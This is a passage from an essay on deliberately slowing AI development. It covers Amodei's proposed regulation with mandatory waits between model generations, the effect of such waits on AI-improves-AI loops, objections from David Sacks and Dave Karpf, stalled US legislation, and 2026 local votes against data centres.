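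AI advisers could draft laws and explain the options much faster, but people would still have to read them, argue and decide whom to trust. Institutions can hurry in an emergency, as they did with vaccines in 2020, but they find it harder to hurry on every subject at once for ten years. A rapid technological advance might therefore change society unevenly, with new weapons and software arriving long before new treatments, treaties or settled opinions about them.

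### Slowing down on purpose

People can also choose to delay AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants Congress to regulate the most advanced developers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, lists the main proposals. Companies would have to assess risks, admit outside auditors and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block dangerous training or releases.

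The waiting period would directly limit the speed of the loop in which AI improves AI. Ord's argument about generation times implies that such a loop can run away only if its rounds keep getting shorter. With a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, no company could complete more than four to six rounds a year, even if all its other work took no time. This would prevent a runaway explosion, but if each round doubled the efficiency of AI, efficiency could still increase 16- to 64-fold every year.

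David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks companies worried about the pace can slow down without asking for anything in return, and that liability for harmful products should restrain them. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

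The objection has some force, because a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so Amodei asks for a rule that binds them all. Liability works best when victims can sue and the company can pay, and neither would be true after a large enough disaster. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a different reason. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself.

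No such law is in force. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation on AI has largely stalled, though that could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The White House may still oppose them. An American law also would not bind developers in China.

Voters can slow AI down more directly by rejecting data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so most were probably not voting on the pace of technological change. Companies can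 often build somewhere else, but each move requires new permits and a new place in the queue for power.
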